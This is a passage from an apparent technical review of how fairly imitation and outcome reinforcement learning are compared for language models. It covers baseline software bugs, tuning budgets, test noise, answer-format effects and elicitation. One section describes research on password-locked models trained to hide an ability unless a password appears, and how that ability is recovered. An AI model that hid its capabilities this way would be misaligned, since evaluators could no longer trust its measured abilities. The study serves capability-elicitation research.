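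A second test measured how useful the teacher was at different points in an answer. The researchers collected student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various places and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Many of these unusually long answers may already have been going badly, so the decline could be gentler on typical ones.

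The derivation above assumed that corrections were equally good at every step, but these results suggest that the quality of a teacher model's corrections varies. They also help explain why Zhang and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they at first distilled only the beginnings of answers. Li and colleagues doubt that on-policy distillation will extend easily to agents that work over many turns, but they did not test any. Agents have at least one advantage over models writing long answers, because test results or error messages can show both student and teacher the current state of the task.

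Very little controlled evidence covers tasks that take many hours. Khatri et al. and Kang et al. both leave agents to future work, and the language-model experiments on scaling and distillation described here used mathematics problems, short programs and chess puzzles as training tasks. Longer tasks are known to make imitation errors more damaging, successful rollouts rarer and a teacher's scores less reliable. These effects weaken different training signals, and nobody has measured which grows fastest on the same set of long tasks.

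## Baseline tuning, software faults and random variation

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods have the same budget. The code that trains one method may have a bug, its settings may be poorly tuned, or its only training run may have gone badly by chance. Any of these can produce a gap of several points between methods whose training signals are equally good.

### Two faults behind a set of published results

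Several research groups have reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation and outcome RL in a single training stage, work better than the usual sequence of imitation followed by RL. For each problem, LUFFY trains on one demonstration and seven of the model's own rollouts. SRFT adds an imitation loss to the RL loss in every batch. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to faulty software and poor settings in the imitation runs used as baselines.

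The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training models on many GPUs. A GPU often lacks the memory for a whole batch of examples, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. To save more GPU memory, it can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, in the computer's main memory and copy the gradients there from the GPU. DeepSpeed copied them only after the first micro-batch, so the optimizer never received the gradients from the others.

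With 64 examples in eight micro-batches, for instance, each update would use only eight of the examples. The GPUs still process all 64, so a FLOP count does not reveal the problem. Training also finishes without an error message, but with a somewhat higher loss and smaller gradients than it should have.

The second fault concerned averaging. The imitation loss should be an average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but some software averaged within each micro-batch first and then averaged those averages:

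$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_k\sum_i \ell_{k,i}}{\sum_k n_k},\qquad L_{\text{faulty}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \ell_{k,i}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one token, n_k is the number of answer tokens in micro-batch k, and K is the number of micro-batches. If one micro-batch contains 1,000 answer tokens and another contains 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as a token in the second. The two formulas agree when every micro-batch contains the same number of tokens. The fault came from code written for pre-training, where the software makes these numbers equal.

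The DeepSpeed fault weakened only the imitation side of the comparison. The mixed-policy methods were trained with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. LUFFY used OpenRLHF, which does, for its separate imitation runs. Prefix-RFT, a third method, took its baseline scores from LUFFY's paper, so those scores have the same problem. Early versions of verl also had the averaging fault, so that fault may have affected both sides.

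Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Imitation software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
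| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, written independently | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The gain from 48.3 to 54.0 is about twelve times its standard error, so random variation can't explain it. The evidence that the averaging fault lowered scores is much weaker. Fixing the fault added 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other, and three runs per row are too few to rule out chance for either gain.

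### How the ranking reversed

With working code, imitation followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. Imitation alone reached 52.2, more than LUFFY's published 50.1.

The gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where imitation followed by RL scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. Llama saw relatively little mathematics in pre-training. When Limozin and colleagues trained it with LUFFY, almost none of its rollouts were correct at first, and it earned little reward throughout training. When they trained it by imitation first, about 60% of its rollouts were correct at the start of RL.

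The main comparison did not use equal compute. Imitation plus the full 500 RL updates takes roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the formulas Limozin and colleagues use, about twice as much as LUFFY. They also tried a version with 50 RL updates and a higher learning rate, which used 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. It averaged 55.6, still ahead of every mixed-policy method. They give no FLOP count for SRFT.

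Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five mixed-policy methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers, whose test set-ups may have differed. Their run of LUFFY scored 46.3, 3.8 points below the published figure, so their version may be missing something from the original. The lead over SRFT does not depend on that run, because it uses SRFT's published score. But SRFT did better on three tests of science and general knowledge, by 62.5 to 59.9. ReLIFT's developers have not released their imitation settings, and HPT's developers gave few details of theirs, so nobody can confirm that the faults affected their baselines.

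The result therefore removes the evidence that mixing the signals beats using them in sequence, at least in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed stage might still improve a model that has already had proper imitation training, but the papers they examined did not test that.

The optimizer fault got through code review in September 2024, in a change meant to correct gradient accumulation, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. A comment on that change had already pointed out the fault, according to the notes on the repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. A later DeepSpeed fault left part of the gradient out of the average, so training differed with the number of examples each GPU processed at once, even when the total batch size was the same.

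Researchers can check for that symptom with little computation by calculating the gradient for one batch whole and then again in pieces. The two results should agree except for rounding. Training the baseline in a second, independent framework is a stronger test, and Limozin and colleagues used it to confirm their repairs.

### Tuning budgets and the best of several runs

SRFT's developers had weakened their imitation baseline in a different way, by using a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues trained with those settings and averaged 48.3 on the benchmarks in the table above. (This matches the score with faulty software only by coincidence.) With LUFFY's settings, the average was 53.8. SRFT itself scores 55.9 on these benchmarks, so its lead over imitation shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

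A method's tuning budget is the number and cost of the trial runs that researchers use to choose its settings. Researchers often spend much more of it on their own method than on the baseline, and report the best run of each. The expected score of the best run rises with the number of runs, even if the method stays the same. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of n runs beats the average run by the following amounts:

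| Number of runs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best run, in points | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

A method with 20 trials would therefore beat an identical method with three trials by about 3 points. Picking the best of several saved versions of a model has a similar but smaller effect, because versions from the same run tend to score similarly.

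This lead will persist when someone retrains with the best settings if the runs differ only because of their settings, but it will disappear if they differ only by chance. With half the variance from each source, about half the lead will remain, or 2.8 of the 5.6 points for the best of 20. Researchers can remove the part due to chance by choosing settings on one set of questions, retraining with new random choices and testing on another set. The part due to settings will remain, so a fair comparison also requires a fair tuning budget.

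Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting how good the best model is likely to be after one trial, two trials and so on. Their estimate, called expected validation performance, uses the trials that researchers have already run, provided they drew the settings at random from a stated range. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original formula gives values that are too low on average, and supplied a corrected one:

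$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,v_{(j)}$$

B is the number of trials, and v₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest score among them. The fraction is the share of all groups of n trials in which that score is the highest.

Suppose five trials of an erratic method score 40, 44, 46, 48 and 52, and five trials of a steady one score 45, 46, 47, 48 and 49. The corrected formula gives these expected best scores:

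| Trials allowed | Erratic method | Steady method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 52.0 | 49.0 |

The steady method is the better choice for a single run, but the erratic one is better if more runs are possible. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a real comparison. Simple logistic regression classified the sentiment of film reviews better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but worse when each had more.

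The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, where it depends on the few highest scores. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 trials per method, the original formula ranked two document classifiers in the wrong order once n reached 20. Even with 50 trials, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20. Researchers who want to compare methods at n = 20 should therefore run considerably more than 20 trials of each.

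### What to match in tuning

Methods given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computing time. In the film-review experiment, training the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. A researcher could run 25 trials of logistic regression in the time one neural-network trial takes.

The same problem arises with training signals. In the earlier worked example, outcome RL took about 11 times as much compute per problem as imitation, so equal tuning compute would allow about two RL trials for every 20 imitation trials. If trial scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 scores on average 5.6 points above the mean and the best of two scores 1.7 above it. RL would therefore be almost 4 points behind even if the two signals were equally good. Equal numbers of trials would put RL at a different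 disadvantage. It usually has more settings to choose, such as the number of rollouts, the sampling temperature and the limits on each update, so the same number of trials covers the possibilities less thoroughly.

How to budget tuning depends on the claim. For the recipe claim, total compute should be equal with tuning included, because a developer choosing a recipe has to tune it too. If RL is harder to tune on that budget, that is a drawback of RL. For the causal claim, the compute used for tuning doesn't matter, and each signal should get enough tuning trials that more wouldn't help.

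Expert effort is harder to match. Years of work on imitation have produced good default settings, and a new method's inventors know from failed attempts which values to avoid, but a count of trials includes neither advantage. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair, partly for this reason. One way to reduce the problem is to let people who favour each method set its search range before trials begin. Everyone should then publish the range, the number of trials and all the scores. In a sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search range.

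A comparison with unequal tuning can still be informative. If the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, tuning it more would not overturn the result, whereas a win for the heavily tuned method may be due to the tuning. Limozin and colleagues' result is of the first, more convincing kind, since they took their imitation settings from earlier papers and report no search of their own. Their improvements to GRPO also came from published work.

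### Chance in the test

Even with good code and fair tuning, a test score is partly luck. AIME 2024 has 30 questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard error of its score is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091$$

The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points in either direction. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would require 2,500 questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on small-scale RL, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

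In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation in nine released models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions.

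They then changed other conditions of the test:

- The sampling temperature, between 0 and 1, moved average scores by up to 15 points.
- Top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, moved them by up to 8.
- Running the same model on five computer clusters gave AIME 2024 scores that differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.
- Changing the evaluation software left one model at 26.6% and moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%. (Prompts and answer formats also mattered.)

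Some of the hardware effect is probably luck. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, five averages of ten runs each will typically span about 4 points even on identical machines. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model. That is sensible, but the choice should be made on questions outside the test set, because using the test questions would be another case of picking the best of n.

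### Which gains survived a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under uniform conditions, running the small benchmarks ten times and the larger ones three times. The table shows scores for the model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and for four models that other groups made from it with RL. The figure after each score is the standard deviation between test runs.

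| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The gains of 10 to 15% that the Open-RS developers had reported on several benchmarks disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider only DeepScaleR's improvement robust, but they may be too strict about some of the others. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, and STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error. But its gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, which suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the older questions (possible contamination is a separate concern).

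RL gains held up better when training started from a base model. Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH500, and it beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks. Other RL models clearly improved on their base models but often scored below the instruction-tuned versions. Models trained to imitate stronger models' reasoning consistently did well. For example, OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, while the instruction-tuned model it started from scored 12.3%.

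Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that imitation currently gives larger and more general gains than RL. This fairly describes the recipes available in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the signals themselves. The imitation models again learned from much stronger models, and the RL models in the table started from one that had already been trained to imitate R1, so they had less room to improve.

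### More runs, more questions and paired tests

Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. At 28.7% accuracy on 30 questions, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Repeated runs of R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of only 4.8 points, so the choice of questions contributes about 6.7 points (the squares add up, so 4.8² + 6.7² ≈ 8.3²). Averaging ten runs reduces the contribution from random variation to 1.5 points, but the total standard error falls only to 6.9. A much more precise estimate of the model's accuracy beyond these 30 questions therefore requires more questions.

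Two models that take the same test get the same mix of easy and hard questions, so a comparison should use the difference on each question, which is called a paired test. Suppose model A gets 70% of 500 questions right and model B gets 73%. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it is little evidence that B is better. But if the models agree on 455 questions, and of the other 45, B alone is right on 30 and A alone on 15, the standard error of the difference is only 1.3 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

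With several attempts per question, the same method applies to the difference in each question's average score. Treating ten attempts at each of 30 questions as 300 independent questions would make the result look much more certain than it is.

### Chance in training

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training signal is better, because training is also random. The seed determines the order of the examples and, in RL, which rollouts the model samples, so a second run of the same recipe produces a different model. Testing one model repeatedly does not measure this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied seeds only during testing, so even DeepScaleR's robust gain was shown for only one trained model.

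*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the random seed. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This variation exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe that the study tested. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

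The number of runs that each method needs follows from the spread σ and the gap Δ that researchers want to detect:

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{21\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a gap of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method and detecting a gap of 3.2 points takes 40, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. These run counts give a 90% chance of detecting a real gap of the given size (the statistical power of the experiment) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists.

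Some training varies far less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems with three seeds per condition and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. Detecting a 2-point gap between methods takes six runs per method when the standard deviation is 1 point and 132 when it is 5 points.

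The spread across seeds can also differ between methods in the same study. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used RL to train an image that accompanies each question. On one tool-use task, three seeds gave scores from 68.4% to 83.2%, while the scores of two methods that train small sets of added parameters stayed within 1.6 points. On four other tasks, the RL method varied less, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points. *SD-Search* (2026), a study of models that answer questions with a search engine, found that an imitation-trained model varied slightly less over five seeds than two RL-trained ones. A single run could therefore be less representative of an RL method than of an imitation method.

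Welch's t-test allows for unequal spreads. It divides the gap between the average scores by a standard error that uses each method's own variance. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares designs for language models, applied it to three runs per design. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, rather than the usual 2. For the three Greek runs, the interval is 73.8 plus or minus 10.9 points. Three runs were still enough to compare the language model designs because the gaps were large relative to the spread.

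Such a test should use one number per training run. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested each of ten runs on three episodes, averaged the three results and calculated the uncertainty from the ten averages. Treating the 30 episodes as independent results would have overstated the evidence, because episodes from the same run are related.

Many of the available comparisons of training signals use only one run per method. In one of them, Palandye and colleagues found that process reward beat outcome reward by 9.9 points. If their runs varied as much as the Greek ones, two runs of the same method would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. Chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap if the standard deviation between runs was 1 point.

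## Elicitation: prompts, answer formats and effort

Training can raise a model's test score without making its answers better. In outcome RL on mathematics, a correct answer earns a reward only if the verifier can find it, so the model learns to write its answers where the verifier looks. If the grader on a later test looks in the same place, it will find nearly all of the trained model's answers, but it may miss correct answers that an untrained model wrote elsewhere.

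Elicitation is the work that testers do to get a model to show what it can do. It covers the prompt, worked examples, sampling settings, tools and the answer extractor, which is the program that finds the final answer in the model's text. A score therefore mixes what the model can do, what it tends to do when asked, and whether the extractor can read the answer. On a test with one right answer per question, these factors multiply:

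$$\text{score}=s\times r\times c$$

Here s is the share of responses that state an answer, r is the share of those answers that the extractor finds, and c is the share of the found answers that are correct. Suppose an untrained model states an answer to 80% of the questions, the extractor finds 60% of those answers, and 70% of the found answers are correct. The score, s × r × c, is 33.6%. If training raises s to 98% and r to 97% but leaves c at 70%, the score nearly doubles to 66.5%, although the answers are no more accurate.

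### The same responses marked twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect on released models. Each test compared a base model with a version that other developers had trained by outcome RL, with no imitation in between. RL-trained models often learn to put the final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it. On a science question about a runner's speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with a sentence naming option B, and its RL-trained version ended with B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

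Lyu marked the same stored responses with extractors copied from public code and with one fixed extractor written for the study. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it marks the response wrong. With either extractor, the gain from RL is the RL model's score minus the base model's. If G_public is the gain with a public extractor (the reported gain) and G_fixed is the gain with the fixed one, then:

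$$\text{format gain}=G_{\text{public}}-G_{\text{fixed}},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{\text{format gain}}{G_{\text{public}}}$$

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points from RL with a box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed one. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project, three built on Qwen models and one on Mistral. Lyu tested them on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, from ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Lyu averaged only the results where the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models in the pair. Over these 46 results, the mean gain was 22.5 points with the public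 extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed one, so 82% of the gain came from a change of format. Including every readable result with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%.

This happens because the base and RL models write their answers in different places. Among the responses the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% from the base models and 58.3% from the RL models contained a box. On free-form mathematics questions, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their answers, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

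The fixed extractor could itself have produced the result, so Lyu also had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. The readers saw neither the correct answer nor which model had written the response. By their readings, format accounted for 77% of the gain. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found an answer. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer that the extractor had missed, and those answers were correct more often for the RL models. The sample was too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

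### How the prompt and the extractor change the gain

Asking for a boxed answer helped the base models only partly. The format share was 86% without the request and 79% with it. Even with the request, the base models used a box in 45% of their readable responses, compared with 70% for the RL models.

An earlier pilot used a differently worded request on one pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its RL version, and found a format share of only 31%. The share was low because most of the gain came from giving a readable answer more often, which the formula above does not count as format gain. The fixed extractor could read an answer in 54.8% of the base model's responses and 75.8% of the RL model's. Of those answers, 55.8% were correct for the base model and 56.7% for the RL model. With a box-only extractor, the RL model gained 18.0 points over the base model, of which 5.6 were format gain, about 11.7 came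 from giving a readable answer more often, and only 0.7 came from better answers. The split is approximate because the two models answered different sets of questions.

The extractor also made a large difference. The next table shows the gain from RL on ARC-Challenge, calculated from the responses of Qwen2.5-7B and its RL version.

| Where the extractor finds the answer | Gain from RL, in points |
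|---|---|
| In a box only | +30.6 |
| In a box or in set phrases (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then any option letter in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor missed 43 of the base model's correct answers, most of which gave the whole option on its own line. The last extractor suits a different prompt, which asks for an "Answer:" line.

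RL can also change where a model puts its answer, causing an extractor to miss it. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, the RL model scored 19 points lower than its base model with the fixed extractor. But among the answers the extractor could read, the RL model was slightly more accurate (75.5% vs. 73.8%).

The 82% did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, and the RL model boxed only 14.8% when not asked, so box-only extractors gave the RL model little advantage. Before generating these responses, Lyu said that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. With only one pair, we can't tell whether the size, the training recipe or the base model made the difference.

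### What this implies for published gains

Lyu does not estimate how much of any published gain comes from answer format. The study used its own prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks for which their developers do not use them. SimpleRL's developers used a different prompt, random sampling and a script based on code that also reads answer letters in the text. The table shows their published MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B beside Lyu's.

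| Source of the scores | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's developers | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Lyu, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Lyu, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

The score after RL is nearly the same in every row, so the size of the gain depends almost entirely on how well the test measured the base model. But the published scores come from different questions and settings, so the table doesn't show how much of the 18.6 points is due to format and how much to ability. Format gain could affect many other published results. In a survey of 18 model releases, Lyu found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain, at least 13 of which relied on answers extracted from generated text.

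Researchers can check for format gain using only the stored responses, without new training. They can name their extractor, report how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and score the stored responses again with a second extractor.

### Baselines that are too low

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven popular papers about new RL methods. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with those from Qwen's own releases or from retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than its starting model did in a better test. Chandak and colleagues suggest that prompts, answer formats, sampling temperatures and limits on answer length caused the low baselines.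 They argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, an RL model must at least beat a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

One of the seven papers was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested RL with deliberately faulty rewards. It reported a score of 49.4% on MATH500 for its starting model, compared with 64.3% in the retest, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper. With correct rewards, RL added 28.8 points, which implies a final score of about 78%. Measured from the retest's 64.3%, the gain would be about 14 points.

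That subtraction mixes two test set-ups, as a reader objected in the comments on the essay. A better set-up might add 15 points to the scores both before and after RL, which would leave the gain at 28.8. Both models should be tested in the same way. The essay's authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They said their main point was only that, if better test settings alone can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether RL has improved reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker charge than saying the claims are false.

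An equal rise of 15 points seems unlikely, because it would put the RL model at about 93%, while Qwen's instruction-tuned model scores a little over 80% on the larger set of problems from which MATH500 comes. Better measurement can also raise one model's score far more than the other's. In Lyu's MMLU table, changing the extractor raised the base model's score by 29.6 points and the RL model's by 1.6. But Lyu found almost no format gain on MATH500 with box-only extractors, so the low baselines there may have had other causes, such as the prompt or the sampling settings.

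### Whether a base model is answering the question

A base model may also fail a test because it isn't answering the question. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that base models are trained to produce likely text rather than correct text. A textbook may print a wrong answer after a question to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with "C" may go on to generate an explanation of why C is wrong. An answer extractor would still count "C" as the model's answer. Fine-tuning on instructions largely removes this ambiguity, because the demonstrations show successful answers.

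Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In a second version, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most models completed nearly all the prompts of both kinds with the name and action that had appeared only once, which in the second version gives the invalid conclusion that Ann had lunch. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were following word patterns and not attempting to reason.

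The experiment doesn't settle that question. A model that tried to reason but made this common error would write the same text, and the prompts never asked for a valid conclusion. The broader argument still applies to comparisons of training signals, because training that turns a base model into one that reliably answers questions will raise its score even if its reasoning stays the same.

Chan and colleagues recommend studying reasoning mainly in instruction-tuned models. These models need less help to attempt questions properly, but they have already had imitation training and often RL, which complicates a comparison of training signals. To find out what a signal adds to a base model, researchers have to test the base model, with enough help to get proper attempts at the questions. Chan and colleagues accept that such help can work and that base-model scores are useful for predicting performance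 after post-training.

### Levels of effort

Testers can put more or less work into elicitation, and each addition has its own weakness.

| Testers provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt with the question | The model may not answer, or may answer where the extractor can't find it |
| An instruction about the answer format | Base models often ignore it |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The model may copy surface features, such as the most frequent answer letter |
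| Sampling settings chosen for each model | Choosing them on the test questions inflates the score |
| Tools, such as a calculator or a search engine | The score also depends on skill with the tool, which only some of the models may have practised |
| Light fine-tuning on a few demonstrations | It may teach new skills as well as reveal existing ones |

Chan and colleagues doubt that worked examples in the prompt are a clean control, because a model may learn only the answer format or how often each answer appears. Learning the format is useful when comparing training signals, since it removes an advantage that training gave the other model. Testers can deal with answer frequency by making each option letter the correct answer equally often in the examples.

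One sampling setting, the limit on answer length, matters especially for base models because many don't stop after answering. In Lyu's tests, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 2,048-token limit on 98.7% of the multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, and the fixed extractor found an answer in 6.7% of its responses. RL could have raised the model's score by many points just by training it to stop after answering.

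### What light fine-tuning reveals

If a few demonstrations give a base model most of the gain from a long RL run, RL probably brought out abilities the model already had, though the demonstrations might have taught it something new. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this ambiguity by hiding a known ability. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

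On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below the target, however many demonstrations they saw. A low score after light fine-tuning can therefore reflect poor demonstrations as much as missing ability.

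RL was less reliable. With only a reward for correct answers, it recovered most of the hidden performance on programming but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

These results may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities by fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning may undo easily. In a toy task, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The researchers also note that an ability that nobody deliberately trained and hid may be harder to bring out.

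Later work measures how little training is enough to elicit an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 10,000 parameters are about one in 800,000. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that when training elicits an existing ability, a few bits of information from a single example can often produce much of the model's best performance, and that teaching a new ability produces a different pattern. Measures like these could show how much of a training signal's effect is elicitation, but neither paper compares imitation with outcome RL.

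Light fine-tuning is a small amount of imitation training, so if only the baseline receives it, the test no longer compares RL with an untrained model. Researchers can instead fine-tune every model on the same few demonstrations, including those that have finished their main training, and count those demonstrations in the supervision budget.

### Equal effort, or effort until gains stop

The simplest rule is to give every model the same prompt, answer extractor, settings and tools. Other researchers can repeat such a test exactly, and no method benefits from a longer search for good prompts. The rule also suits a developer who wants to know how a model will perform with the prompts its users will write. For that developer, answering reliably in the right format is a real improvement.

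But equal effort doesn't remove the advantage of a familiar format. In Lyu's main experiment, both models in each pair received the same prompts and extractors, and most of the gain still came from format.

The alternative is to keep improving the elicitation for each model until its score stops rising. This comes closer to measuring what the models can do. Lyu cites an experiment by Wang and Heckel (2026), who first adapted every model, including the base models, to the benchmark's format with a short round of RL on the test task. The gap between fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. However, this adaptation changed the weights, so it may have taught the base models more than the format. Elicitation with no limit on effort eventually becomes training, and it takes a lot of resources. Failing to find a better prompt also doesn't prove that none exists.

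To test the recipe claim, researchers usually need to put equal effort into eliciting each model's performance under the conditions in which people will use it. To test a causal claim about ability, they need to add effort until scores stop improving. They can test both claims by running every model at each level of effort and publishing all the scores. If a 20-point lead with a plain prompt falls to 4 points with worked examples and suitable sampling settings, most of the lead came from elicitation. If it stays near 20, it more likely reflects a difference in ability.

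The stopping rule should allow for chance. On 500 questions, the difference between two prompts can have a standard error of more than a point, even in a paired test, so a rule that stops when a new prompt adds less than one point would depend mostly on noise. Researchers should fix the threshold in advance, give each model the same number of trials at each level, and choose prompts using questions that are not in the final test.

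## Matching the number of attempts at test time

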